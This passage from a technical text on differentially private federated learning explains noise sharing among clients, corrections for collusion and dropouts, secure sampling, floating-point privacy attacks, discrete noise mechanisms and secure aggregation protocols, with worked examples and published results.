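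On the donations dataset, the gradient method's relative loss on test data was on the order of 0.01. The output method did worse because averaging models loses accuracy even without noise when each model is trained on 50 records. Both methods still did far better than the versions in which each party added its own noise.

The output method needs one secure computation and the gradient method needs 1,500, so for convex models the output method suits a few parties that each have plenty of data. The gradient method works better for many small parties. It also doesn't require hiding the intermediate models, since the total ε covers all of them.

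The proof for the output method limits the length of the change in the whole parameter vector. Independent Laplace noise on each parameter instead requires a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, which can be √d times larger for d parameters. The traffic data had 122 features, so anyone who copies the method with independent noise could need about 11 times the scale in the formula.

Second, when the parties differ in size, n is the size of the smallest, because a plain average gives each of its records the most influence. With nine hospitals of 5,000 patients each and a clinic of 50, m·n is 500, although there are 45,050 patients in all. Weighting each party's model by its number of records fixes this. A record in a party of size n_j moves that party's model by at most 2G/(n_jλ), so with weight n_j/N, where N is the total number of records, it moves the average by at most 2G/(Nλ). Since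 N is 45,050, the noise falls by a factor of 90.

For client-level privacy, clients should be weighted equally instead, since a large client would otherwise have more influence for the noise to hide. *Protecting Data from all Parties* (Grivet Sébert, Sirdey and colleagues, 2022) made this change in a system that combines encryption with noise added by the clients. It lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 81.0% to 80.2%.

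### Who draws the noise

Suppose 100 clients each clip their update to a length of at most 1. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise on the sum divided by this clipping bound, so a multiplier of 1 means the sum needs noise of standard deviation 1. By the exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism, one such round has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one client.

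| Who draws the noise | Each one draws | Noise on the sum | Noise on the mean | Who can remove the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, enough to protect itself alone | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | Nobody else |
| All clients, in portions | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | Colluding clients, in part |
| One server | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | The server |
| Three servers, each drawing the full amount | 1 | 1.7 | 0.017 | All three servers together |
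| Several parties, by joint sampling | No separate amount | 1 | 0.01 | All of the parties together |

With n clients, the tenfold gap between the first two rows becomes a factor of √n. Clients can each add a portion of the noise only if encryption or secure aggregation hides their individual updates.

The simplest option is to have a single server generate the noise, as Yıldırım and colleagues do in their encrypted designs. Grivet Sébert and colleagues avoid this because the server could reveal the noise to a client or to someone who uses the finished model. Having three servers each add the full amount of noise gives good protection for little extra work. Enough noise remains as long as one server keeps its share secret, and the noise on the mean is still less than a fifth of what it would be if every client protected itself alone.

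### Correcting for collusion and dropouts

Clients that each draw a portion of the noise know what they drew, so they can pool their portions and subtract them from the released sum. If 20 of the 100 clients do this, the variance of the remaining noise falls from 1 to 0.8, and ε rises from 4.4 to about 5.0. If 99 clients do it, the last client is protected only by its own noise, which has a variance of 0.01, and ε is about 92, which amounts to no guarantee.

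The remedy is for the honest clients to supply the full amount of noise between them. To tolerate 20 colluders, each client draws noise with variance 1/80 instead of 1/100. This raises the total variance to 100/80 = 1.25 and the noise on the mean from 0.01 to about 0.011. In *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy*, Fu and Wang (2024) give the general rule of dividing the variance by 1 − α when a fraction α of clients may collude. Guarding against 99 colluders would multiply the variance by 100, and each client would again be adding enough noise to protect itself without the others.

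In their measurements on click counts from a Hungarian news site, the squared error rose fivefold when one third of participants colluded and nearly a hundredfold when 90% did, far more than the factors of 1.5 and 10 that the rule predicts. The rule follows directly from adding the variances of independent noise, so it is a better basis for design than these measurements.

Even without collusion, a client can subtract its own portion of the noise. This hardly matters in a large group. With 1,000 clients in each round, Grivet Sébert and colleagues had an ε of 5.306 against an outsider and 5.313 against a participant. But the effect is large in a small group. If two hospitals each draw half the noise variance, either can remove its own half, so each must draw the full variance.

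The same arithmetic applies when clients drop out before sending their updates, because their portions of the noise are missing. If 20 of 100 clients may drop out, each needs a variance of 1/80. If another 20 may collude, only 60 honest clients may be left, so each needs 1/60. But if all 100 clients send updates, the total variance is 1.67, which is more noise than the model needs.

Dordis, a federated learning system published in 2024, removes this surplus with a scheme called XNoise. With 100 clients and up to 20 dropouts, it works as follows:

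1. Each client builds its noise from 21 independent pieces and generates each piece from a short random seed. The first piece has variance 1/100, the second 1/99 − 1/100, the third 1/98 − 1/99 and so on, so that all the pieces together have variance 1/80.
2. The clients secret-share their seeds, add all their noise to their updates and send the results through secure aggregation.
3. If five clients drop out, the other 95 need a variance of only 1/95 each, which the first six pieces provide. They reveal the seeds of the other 15 pieces, and the server regenerates those pieces and subtracts them.
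4. If a client disappears during step 3, the others use their shares to recover its seeds.

The released sum then has a noise variance of exactly 1. A server that understated the number of dropouts would get too many seeds, so the clients need their own reliable record of who dropped out.

### Sampling noise that nobody knows

Joint sampling avoids the collusion penalty, because the parties generate the noise as secret shares and never open it. The idea goes back to Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, who designed protocols for generating shares of noise that stay secure when some participants cheat. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, describe a current version built from coin tosses. To draw whole-number Laplace noise of scale 10, the parties proceed as follows:

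1. **Toss fair coins.** Each party secretly shares a random bit, and the parties combine the bits with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the number of ones is odd. The result is random as long as one party's bit is.
2. **Turn them into biased coins.** To get heads with probability 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, the parties toss three fair coins and find the first place where the tosses differ from 1, 0, 1. If the binary number has a 1 in that place, the result is heads. For example, the tosses 1, 0, 0 differ in the third place and give heads. The computation always goes through every place, so nobody learns where the difference was.
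3. **Build a number from biased coins.** Each binary digit of the number gets its own coin. The digit worth 2^i is 1 with probability e^(−2^i/10) / (1 + e^(−2^i/10)), which is 0.475 for the ones, 0.450 for the twos and 0.401 for the fours. If only the ones and fours come up, the number is 5.
4. **Choose zero or a sign.** One more coin sets the noise to zero about 5% of the time. Otherwise the parties add 1 to the number and a fair coin picks the sign, so 5 becomes 6 or −6.
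5. **Add and reveal.** The parties add their shares of the noise to their shares of the true sum, and open only the total.

The third step works because the binary digits of a geometric random number are independent of each other. For Gaussian noise, the parties draw several Laplace candidates and use further coin flips to accept or reject each one, with probabilities chosen so that accepted candidates follow a Gaussian distribution. They then secretly select the first accepted candidate. They have to fix the number of candidates in advance, because stopping at the first success would make the running time reveal the number of tries.

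Joint sampling takes far more work than adding up portions. In Fu and Wang's 2024 benchmark, adding up portions for 4,096 Gaussian values took 3.3 seconds. Joint sampling that also withstood active cheating took about 0.2 seconds per value, or nearly 14 minutes for all 4,096.

The newer protocol assumes that the parties follow its rules. With two parties, it takes 0.0017 seconds per Gaussian value on a local network and 0.10 seconds on a simulated long-distance connection. For the 486,654-parameter network that Grivet Sébert and colleagues trained, each round would take about 14 minutes locally or 13.5 hours over the long-distance connection, with roughly 63 gigabytes of traffic. A single release of a 122-parameter model would take 12 seconds over the long-distance connection. Joint sampling therefore suits output noise on a small convex model. For a neural network that needs noise in every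 round, it is usually more practical for each client to add a portion of the noise. Because the noise does not depend on the data, the parties can also prepare it before training starts if they know the scale they will need.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by using secure computation only for the shared part of the model. Three servers update that part and add noise to it, while the clients run their own parts unencrypted. The guarantee assumes that at most one server is corrupt.

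Some earlier systems drew noise with standard deviation 1 inside the secure computation and then multiplied it by the scale they needed. Fu and Wang found that this can destroy the differential privacy guarantee. Secure computation stores numbers as multiples of a small fixed step, so noise that has been multiplied by 3 can only be a multiple of 3 steps. Suppose the true sum is 20 steps without a certain record and 21 with it. If the released value is 26 steps, the record must be absent, because the noise can be 6 steps but not 5.

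They tested this on DP-BREM⁺, a federated learning system, with 100 clients and a network of 26,010 parameters. Its released code did not include the secure sampler, so they built one from the paper's description. When the scale was 2 or more, the attack always picked the right one of two candidate datasets from a single round, without breaking any encryption, although the system's stated ε for the whole training was about 1. The coin protocol avoids the flaw by drawing the noise directly at the right scale, so every multiple of the step is possible. Rounding can also weaken privacy on a single trusted machine. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, warn that small numerical errors in continuous noise can entirely destroy privacy, and propose whole-number noise instead.

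### Checking that a party added its noise

When each client supplies a portion of the noise, a dishonest client can send no noise to make the model more accurate, or enormous noise to ruin it. Secure aggregation hides both kinds of cheating. In joint sampling, a party that always enters zeros as its bits does not bias the result, because the other parties' bits still make every coin random.

For noise generated in portions, Fu and Wang's benchmark includes a statistical test that runs inside the secure computation. The parties keep the noise separate from the updates and use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the noise with the intended distribution. The computation reveals only whether the noise passed. For 4,096 Gaussian values, the test increased the running time from 3.3 seconds to about 1,600 seconds.

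The test detects large deviations better than small ones. If one client in 100 sends zeros, the total variance falls by 1%, but random variation changes the measured variance of 4,096 values by about 2%. Testing each client's portion separately would catch that client but take even longer. At the test's 5% error rate, about five of 100 honest clients would also fail each round, so a builder would need to set a stricter threshold or wait for repeated failures before excluding anyone.

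Cryptographic proofs can replace the statistics, as in a scheme by Ari Biswas and Graham Cormode. A party commits to a list of secret bits, so it can't change them later, and proves that each one is 0 or 1 without revealing it. Everyone then tosses public coins, and each coin that lands heads flips the corresponding secret bit. The number of ones in the final list is the noise. It follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a bell curve when the list is long, and the others can check that the party added exactly this amount. But the party still knows its own noise, so the correction for collusion still applies.

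## Fitting noisy parameters into the integers that encryption and secret sharing use

Privacy proofs for Gaussian noise assume real numbers with unlimited precision. Secret shares and BFV ciphertexts hold integers below a modulus m, and CKKS accepts fractions but converts them to scaled integers internally. The noisy parameters therefore have to be rounded, which can invalidate the privacy proof.

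If one trusted server adds Gaussian noise to the finished sum and then rounds it, the privacy guarantee still holds, because the rounding is post-processing. This argument does not apply when each client rounds its own noisy update, because the rounded total then depends on more than the noisy sum, and the Gaussian guarantee covers only that sum. For example, if two clients hold the noisy values 0.4 and 0.4, both round to 0 and the total is 0. If they hold 0.8 and 0, the total is 1, although the exact sum is 0.8 in both cases. Grivet Sébert and colleagues point out that the sum of rounded Gaussian portions follows a distribution with no simple formula. According to Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Skellam Mixture Mechanism*, earlier systems largely neglected the problem.

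### Why ordinary floating-point noise is unsafe

Computers round numbers even before encryption. They usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about 16), so larger numbers are spaced further apart.

Suppose a machine stores numbers to four significant digits and releases a total plus noise. The total is 100 with one person's record and 0 without it. If the output is 1.234, the record can't be in the data, whatever the scale of the noise. With the record, the noise would have to be −98.766, which has five digits. The nearest values the machine can store, −98.77 and −98.76, would give outputs of 1.23 and 1.24.

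In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) found this kind of flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then available. The logarithm that turns uniform random numbers into Laplace noise worsens the flaw because it skips some values and repeats others. When the true count was either 100 or 101 and the stated ε was one millionth, a single answer ruled out one of the two counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov then attacked PINQ, one of the four systems, and rebuilt a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the total stated ε stayed below one millionth.

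Gaussian noise has the same weakness. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) attacked the standard Gaussian generators in NumPy, PyTorch and Go. They also attacked DP-SGD as implemented in Opacus, Facebook's privacy library, and could tell whether a training batch contained a particular record with up to 92.56% success.

One repair that works is to round the result to a coarse step after adding the noise. Mironov proved this for steps about as coarse as the noise itself. Rounding only the noise before adding it fails, because two datasets whose true values are half a step apart can then never produce the same output. Other repairs have had mixed results. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes new attacks on the defences in three privacy libraries, diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, then proposes a method with a proof.

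Whole-number noise avoids the flaw if the true value is also a whole number, but it can leak information through timing. Common samplers for discrete noise toss simulated coins until one lands heads, so larger noise takes longer to draw. Jin and colleagues timed the sampler and recovered values hidden by discrete Laplace noise with up to 99.65% success. Clients can guard against this by drawing their noise before the round starts, as long as nobody can time that step.

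### From an update to integers and back

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, set out a full conversion. Suppose 100 clients take part, the clipping bound is 1, and the noise on the sum should have a standard deviation of 1. The clients use a scale of 1,024, so one whole-number step stands for 1/1,024, and a modulus m of 2¹⁸, or 262,144. Each client does the first six steps:

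1. Clip the update to a length of at most 1.
2. Optionally, rotate it. The client flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates and multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix that spreads its length evenly. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All clients use the same public random signs.
3. Multiply by the scale. A coordinate of −0.3 becomes −307.2.
4. Round at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers, with probabilities that keep the average correct. Here the result is −307 with probability 80% and −308 with probability 20%.
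5. Add a portion of whole-number noise. The sum needs a standard deviation of 1,024 steps, so each of the 100 clients draws noise of 102.4 steps. If a client has −307 and draws −95, it gets −402.
6. Reduce modulo m. The number −402 becomes 261,742.
7. The aggregation protocol adds the clients' numbers modulo m.
8. Whoever receives the sum decodes it: subtract m from any coordinate above m/2, divide by the scale and undo the rotation.

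The modulus has to cover every total that could plausibly occur. Without rotation, one coordinate can be as large as 1 for every client, so the sum can reach 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 steps in either direction. Six standard deviations of noise add 6,144, so the total stays within ±108,544 except with a probability of about two in a billion. That range contains 217,089 integers, more than the 131,072 that 17 bits can represent, so the modulus needs 18 bits.

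With 16 bits, m is 65,536 and the decoder can return only values between about −32 and 32. If the true sum is 50, or 51,200 steps, the decoder subtracts 65,536 to get −14,336 and returns −14. The update then moves the model in the wrong direction, and the output contains no sign of the error. This error, called wrap-around, always shifts the result by a multiple of m divided by the scale, which is 64 here.

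Wrap-around harms accuracy but not privacy. Reducing each client's number and then the sum gives the same result as reducing the exact noisy sum once, so wrap-around is post-processing.

### Trading bits against noise

Rotation allows a much smaller modulus. Suppose the model has 2²⁰ parameters, about a million. After rotation, an update of length 1 has coordinates of around 0.001, and 100 of them add up to about 0.1 even if all the clients agree. The noise now takes up most of the range. Kairouz and colleagues choose the scale s so that the modulus covers k standard deviations on each side:

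m / s = 2k · √(c²n²/d + n/(4s²) + σ²)

where c is the clipping bound, n the number of clients, d the number of parameters and σ the standard deviation of the noise on the sum. The three terms account for the updates, the rounding and the noise. With k = 6 and a scale of 1,024, the example needs about 12,350 values, so 14 bits are enough. A smaller k would allow a finer scale in the same number of bits, with less rounding error but more frequent wrap-around.

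Rounding also affects privacy, because it can make an update longer than the clipping bound. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a vector whose coordinates are all 0.01 could round to a vector of ones. In the million-parameter model, rounding could lengthen a clipped update from 1,024 steps to 2,048, so the noise would have to double to give the same privacy.

Kairouz and colleagues limit this with conditional rounding, in which a client repeats the random rounding until the result is short enough. With their settings, each attempt succeeds at least 39% of the time. The retries introduce a slight bias because they discard long results. In the example, conditional rounding lowers the limit on the length from 2 to 1.12, so the clients need 12% more noise than the Gaussian formula gives. With a scale of 4,096, the extra noise falls below 1%, but each parameter takes 16 bits instead of 14.

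This agrees with the experiments. When Kairouz and colleagues averaged random vectors, 16 bits per coordinate nearly matched the accuracy of adding ordinary Gaussian noise centrally. Training can fail with too few bits. When a model with five million parameters was trained to predict tags for Stack Overflow questions, the 12-bit runs converged only at the weakest privacy level, ε = 15.

### Discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise

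The noise in step 5 needs a distribution whose sum has a known privacy guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian, which gives each whole number x a probability proportional to

e^(−x²/(2σ²)).

A single discrete Gaussian has the same privacy parameter ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) as the continuous one. But the sum of two discrete Gaussians isn't quite a discrete Gaussian, so the proof has to bound the difference. If n clients each draw noise with standard deviation σ, measured in steps, then the sum has

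ρ ≤ ½ · (Δ/(σ√n) + τ√d)², with τ = 10 · Σ e^(−2π²σ²k/(k+1)),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The correction τ√d shrinks extremely fast as the noise grows. With 100 clients and a million parameters, it is about 0.55 if each client's noise has a standard deviation of one step, which is enough to spoil the guarantee. At three steps it is below 10⁻³⁰. Each client in the worked example draws noise of about 102 steps, so the correction makes no difference there. It matters when a great many clients each add very little noise.

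Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, avoid the correction by drawing noise from a Skellam distribution. This is the distribution of the difference between two independent Poisson variables with the same mean. A Poisson variable is a random count, such as the number of calls an office receives in an hour. When clients add independent Skellam noise, the total noise is exactly Skellam, however little each client adds.

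The proof has a small cost elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues measure privacy loss by Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that depends on a chosen order α. For noise of variance μ, the loss is at most

αΔ₂²/(2μ) + min( ((2α − 1)Δ₂² + 6Δ₁)/(4μ²), 3Δ₁/(2μ) )

where Δ₂ is the usual sensitivity and Δ₁ is the largest possible sum of absolute changes. The first term is the loss for Gaussian noise and the second is the surcharge. In the million-parameter example at α = 10, the surcharge is about a millionth of the first term.

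Skellam noise is also easier to deploy, because standard numerical software includes Poisson samplers. But many of these samplers use floating-point arithmetic, so the integers they return follow the intended distribution only approximately. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues on handwritten characters, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow posts, Skellam noise performed as well as both discrete and ordinary Gaussian noise, given enough bits.

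Both mechanisms still need conditional rounding. Bao and colleagues remove that step by drawing the noise from a mixture of two shifted Skellam distributions, so a fractional input gives an integer output. They report that their models are more accurate than those trained with either earlier method at the same privacy level.

### Poisson quantisation after Gaussian noise

Grivet Sébert and colleagues keep the Gaussian noise and change the rounding. Each client adds its portion of ordinary Gaussian noise to its clipped update. It then replaces each noisy coordinate x with

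Q(x) = h · Y + b

where h is the size of a step, b is a fixed number below every possible x, and Y is a Poisson variable with mean (x − b)/h. The average of Q(x) is x, so this is another form of random rounding.

It works because the sum of independent Poisson variables is a Poisson variable whose mean is the sum of their means. Quantising the clients' values and then adding them gives the same distribution as adding the exact values and quantising the total. The two clients in the opening example now produce totals with the same distribution whether they hold 0.4 and 0.4 or 0.8 and 0. Quantisation therefore counts as post-processing of a Gaussian sum, and the Gaussian guarantee holds for any step size. The builder can also use the tight accounting methods developed for Gaussian noise. For one round with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact Gaussian formula gives an ε of 4.4, while the general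 conversion that Kairouz and colleagues use gives about 4.7.

The proof requires a lower limit on x. True Gaussian noise has none, but Grivet Sébert and colleagues argue that practical samplers have one. NumPy's sampler can't return a value more than 15.81 standard deviations from zero, and a true Gaussian would do so with probability below 10⁻⁵⁵. The paper's analysis treats the sampler as otherwise perfect, the assumption that Mironov, and also Jin and colleagues, attacked. The random quantisation probably blocks those attacks, since every whole-number output remains possible whatever x is, but the paper doesn't prove this.

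Poisson quantisation is noisier than ordinary random rounding. Its variance is h(x − b), so it grows with the distance from b as well as with the step size. In the example with 100 clients, b is about −2.58, and at a scale of 1,024 quantisation adds a variance of 0.25 to the sum. The methods compare as follows:

| | Discrete Gaussian | Skellam | Gaussian, then Poisson quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
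| Noise on the sum | Almost discrete Gaussian | Exactly Skellam | Gaussian plus quantisation noise |
| The proof requires | A limit on rounding, and enough noise from each client | A limit on rounding | A lower limit on every noisy value |
| Standard deviation at scale 1,024, if an ideal Gaussian needs 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| The same at scale 4,096 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Bits at scale 1,024, without rotation | 18 | 18 | 19 |

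With enough bits, the choice of method hardly affects accuracy. Skellam noise is safer when few bits are available or each client's portion is tiny. Poisson quantisation has the simplest proof.

### An encrypted experiment on handwriting

Grivet Sébert and colleagues tested their method on FEMNIST, with 3,596 writers as clients. Training ran for 100 rounds, with 1,000 clients in each. The network had 486,654 parameters. The clipping bound was 1, the noise on the sum had a standard deviation of 6, and the quantisation step was 0.0001. The final model classified 76.84% of characters correctly, with a client-level ε of 5.31 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

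They changed the training one piece at a time to see where accuracy was lost:

| Change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Baseline without differential privacy | 84.60% |
| 100 rounds instead of 200 | 83.58% |
| More clients in total and in each round | 81.04% |
| Equal weight for every client | 80.21% |
| Clipping | 79.26% |
| Poisson quantisation | 79.03% |
| Reduction modulo m | 79.07% |
| Gaussian noise | 76.84% |

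The noise accounts for 2.2 of the 7.8 points lost. More than half of the loss comes from the first three changes, which make the privacy analysis more favourable. Fitting the numbers into integers caused essentially none of it, since a model trained with noise but without quantisation or the modulus also reached 76.84%.

The ε of 5.31 includes the privacy gained from choosing clients at random in each round, so it applies only if the attacker doesn't know who took part. On average, a writer took part in about 28 rounds. The exact Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 8.5 against an attacker who knows which rounds those were.

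The clients encrypted their updates with BFV, which packed 8,192 parameters into each ciphertext, so 60 ciphertexts held the whole model. Adding 1,000 encrypted updates took 26 seconds. A full round took about 12 minutes, excluding communication, so encryption accounted for 3.6% of the computing time. The abstract of the published version, *Combining homomorphic encryption and differential privacy in federated learning*, gives an overhead of 0.2% to 1.1%, depending on whether the clients share a single key or use threshold decryption.

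The model trained normally with a 26-bit modulus and learned nothing with fewer bits. This cutoff comes from the offset b. Each client's noise has a standard deviation of 0.19, so under NumPy's bound it can go no lower than −3, and clipping allows the update itself to add another −1. With b at about −4, an update near zero becomes 40,000 steps, and the sum over 1,000 clients is about 40 million. A 25-bit modulus only reaches 33.6 million, so nearly every coordinate of the sum would wrap around.

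The clients could probably have used fewer bits. They know the sum should lie near 40 million, so the decoder could pick the candidate closest to that value instead of assuming a number between 0 and m. With typical updates, about 20 bits would then be enough for the updates and the noise.

### Using the encryption's own error as privacy noise

Lattice-based encryption already adds a small random error to every ciphertext. This error can also provide differential privacy if the builder designs it for both purposes.

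In *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021) have each client mask its update using learning with errors, the lattice problem behind schemes such as BFV and CKKS. Someone who knows a public random vector a can't feasibly tell a·s + e from a random number, where s is a secret vector and e is a small error. Each client uses its portion of the privacy noise as the error.

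A toy version with single numbers and the modulus 101 shows how the server removes the masks. Let a be 17. The first client has the value 10, the secret 5 and the noise 1, so it sends 10 + 17·5 + 1 = 96. The second has 20, 8 and −2, so it sends 20 + 17·8 − 2 = 154, which is 53 modulo 101. The server adds 96 and 53 to get 48 modulo 101. The clients use a secure computation to reveal only the sum of their secrets, 13. The server subtracts 17·13, which is 19 modulo 101, and gets 29, the true total of 30 plus the combined noise of −1.

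In the real protocol, the secrets are much shorter than the updates, so the slow secure computation handles only short vectors. With 500 clients and 20,000 parameters, the server takes a few seconds, compared with several minutes for the earlier protocol that Stevens and colleagues use as a benchmark. Their models reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε of at most 2, and 70% on CIFAR-10 with ε of at most 4.

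The privacy proof works because the clients choose the error. They draw it from a discrete Gaussian distribution, independently of the data, make it as large as differential privacy requires and leave it in the released sum. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the clients are honest, and the stated privacy loss allows for the rest adding no noise. It also requires that the attacker can't solve the lattice problem, because breaking a mask would expose an update with only one client's portion of noise.

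The error that an encryption scheme itself produces is much harder to use as noise for differential privacy. BFV leaves none of it in the output. CKKS leaves an error of around 10⁻⁷, less than a millionth of the 0.27 noise required for the linear classifier trained on 10,000 records.

The CKKS error also depends on the data. When a server multiplies two encrypted numbers x and y that carry errors e₁ and e₂, it gets

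(x + e₁)(y + e₂) = xy + x·e₂ + y·e₁ + e₁e₂

so larger hidden numbers produce larger errors. If x is 0 without a certain record and 10 with it, the size of the error can itself reveal whether the record is present. Ogilvie (2023), in *Differential Privacy for Free?*, identifies this as a critical barrier and proves guarantees that take it into account. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large parameters, the error alone gave an ε of about 2 after 50 training steps. So the approach can work for a simple model with a fixed sequence of operations, but the proof is specific to that computation. No comparable result exists for the deep networks that most federated systems train.

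Releasing the error can also put the secret key at risk, as in threshold decryption. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the developers of the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, warns that decrypted CKKS results can leak the key this way. The fresh noise that protects the key has to hide the largest error the computation could produce. A builder who has to add this noise anyway can make it large enough for differential privacy too, and base the privacy proof on it alone.

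## Building the protocol when parties hold different records

When all parties hold the same columns, each can train the model on its own records, so a training round only has to produce a noisy sum of their updates. Each client clips its update, converts it to whole numbers, adds its portion of the noise and hides the result. The server combines the hidden updates, and only the noisy total is revealed. Builders usually hide the updates with random masks that cancel out when added, or with homomorphic encryption whose decryption key is split among several parties. A slower alternative is to secret-share the records and run all the training on the shares.

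### Masks that cancel out

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed the mask protocol for phones, which often lose their connection and can't easily contact each other. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask disappears from the sum. A round works as follows:

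1. **Exchange keys.** Each client creates a secret key and a public key for the masks, and the server passes the public keys around. Any two clients can then compute the same secret seed, which the server can't work out. A separate pair of keys encrypts the messages that clients send each other through the server.
2. **Share the secrets.** Each client draws a private seed for a mask of its own. It splits this seed and its secret mask key with Shamir's scheme, and sends every other client one share of each.
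3. **Send the masked update.** A pseudorandom generator expands each seed into a mask as long as the model. The client adds its masks to its noisy update and sends the result.
4. **Remove the masks.** The server announces who has dropped out. The remaining clients send it their shares of the survivors' private seeds and of the dropouts' mask keys, and the server rebuilds and subtracts the masks that are still in the sum.

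Written as a formula, client u with noisy update x_u sends

y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + Σ_{v>u} G(s_uv) − Σ_{v<u} G(s_uv) mod m

where G is the generator, b_u is the private seed and s_uv is the seed that u shares with client v. Here is a round with three clients and the modulus 101:

| Client | Noisy update | Private mask | Pairwise masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | +40 with B, +70 with C | 26 |
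| B | 7 | 33 | −40 with A, +25 with C | 25 |
| C | 9 | 60 | −70 with A, −25 with B | 75 |

The numbers sent add up to 126, or 25 modulo 101. The server subtracts the private masks, which total 105, and gets 21, the sum of the updates. If C drops out before sending anything, A and B's numbers add up to 51. The server then subtracts their private masks (45) and the masks they shared with C (95), and gets 12 modulo 101, the sum of A's and B's updates (5 + 7).

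The private masks protect clients that are merely slow. Suppose the server has rebuilt C's pairwise masks and C's message of 75 then arrives. Removing the pairwise masks leaves 69, which is C's update of 9 plus its private mask of 60, so the update is still hidden. This works only if honest clients never release shares of both secrets for the same client.

A dishonest server could try to get both of the secrets that mask a client's update by telling clients different things about who dropped out. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) counters this by raising the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. More than half of the clients must contribute if the server is honest-but-curious, two thirds if it may lie about dropouts, and four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory. The 2017 version adds a step in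 which the surviving clients sign a common list of who remains. It also needs an independent register of public keys, without which the server could invent clients and control their masks.

The masks cancel out in the total, but the noise remains. Since a round can finish with only two thirds of the clients, each client must add enough noise that the honest clients among those two thirds supply the full amount.

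Masking adds little to the upload. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters of 16 bits each, a client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, because a sum of 1,024 such parameters needs 26 bits. Keys and shares account for only 0.11 of the 1.73.

The server's work grows much faster. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server must rebuild 900 private masks and 90,000 pairwise ones, each as long as the model. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), this takes most of the protocol's running time.

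### Encryption with a divided key

Truex, Steinke and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, use threshold Paillier encryption for a group of organisations, such as hospitals in one city. The design has a trust parameter t, the minimum number of parties that don't collude. For n parties, a round works as follows:

1. The server asks every party for a quantity, such as a count or a set of trained parameters.
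2. Each party computes it on its own records and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/(t − 1), where σ² is the variance that the privacy guarantee requires.
3. Each party encrypts the result, and the server adds up the ciphertexts.
4. The server sends the encrypted total to n − t + 1 parties. Each applies its share of the key, and the server combines their answers to read the total.

The same parameter thus sets both the noise and the decryption threshold. With ten parties and a required variance of 1, the settings are:

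| Parties assumed honest (t) | Variance each party adds | Variance of the total | Key shares needed to decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Dividing by t − 1 rather than t accounts for a party that subtracts its own noise from the total. With t = 10, the other nine parties still supply exactly the required variance. But a single key share can then decrypt any ciphertext, so a party that intercepted another's ciphertext could read it. A builder can avoid this by choosing a higher decryption threshold than the formula gives. At t = 2, each party adds enough noise to protect itself without the others' noise, so encryption no longer improves accuracy.

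Truex and colleagues tested three kinds of model and measured their quality with the F1-score, which is 1 for a perfect model. The score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that the model finds.

A decision tree sorts records through a series of tests on their attributes, and the parties only need to add up counts to choose each test. The data was 12,960 applications to nursery schools, with eight attributes. The privacy budget has to cover every level of the tree and every attribute the parties consider, but it isn't divided among nodes on the same level, because they hold different records. With a total ε of 0.5 and a tree of depth four, each count used to compare attributes gets an ε of about 0.003, which gives Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 450.

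With ten parties and no collusion, the F1-score stayed above 0.8 for every ε down to 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the score held steady as the researchers split the data among more parties. When each party instead added enough noise to protect itself alone, the tree did little better than random guessing with 25 parties, and worse with 100.

**Neural network.** Ten parties trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits for 100 passes through the data. The F1-scores were:

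| Stated ε | One trusted party holds all the data | Encryption and reduced noise | Each party protects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. On a dataset of 6,000 records with 5,000 features, the encrypted system scored 0.87, almost the same as central training with noise. Training without noise scored 0.99. When the parties assumed that only half of them were honest, the score was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when each party protected itself. But the privacy guarantee was weak, with an ε of 5 and a δ of 0.0059. In the worst case, that δ would expose about 35 of the 6,000 records.

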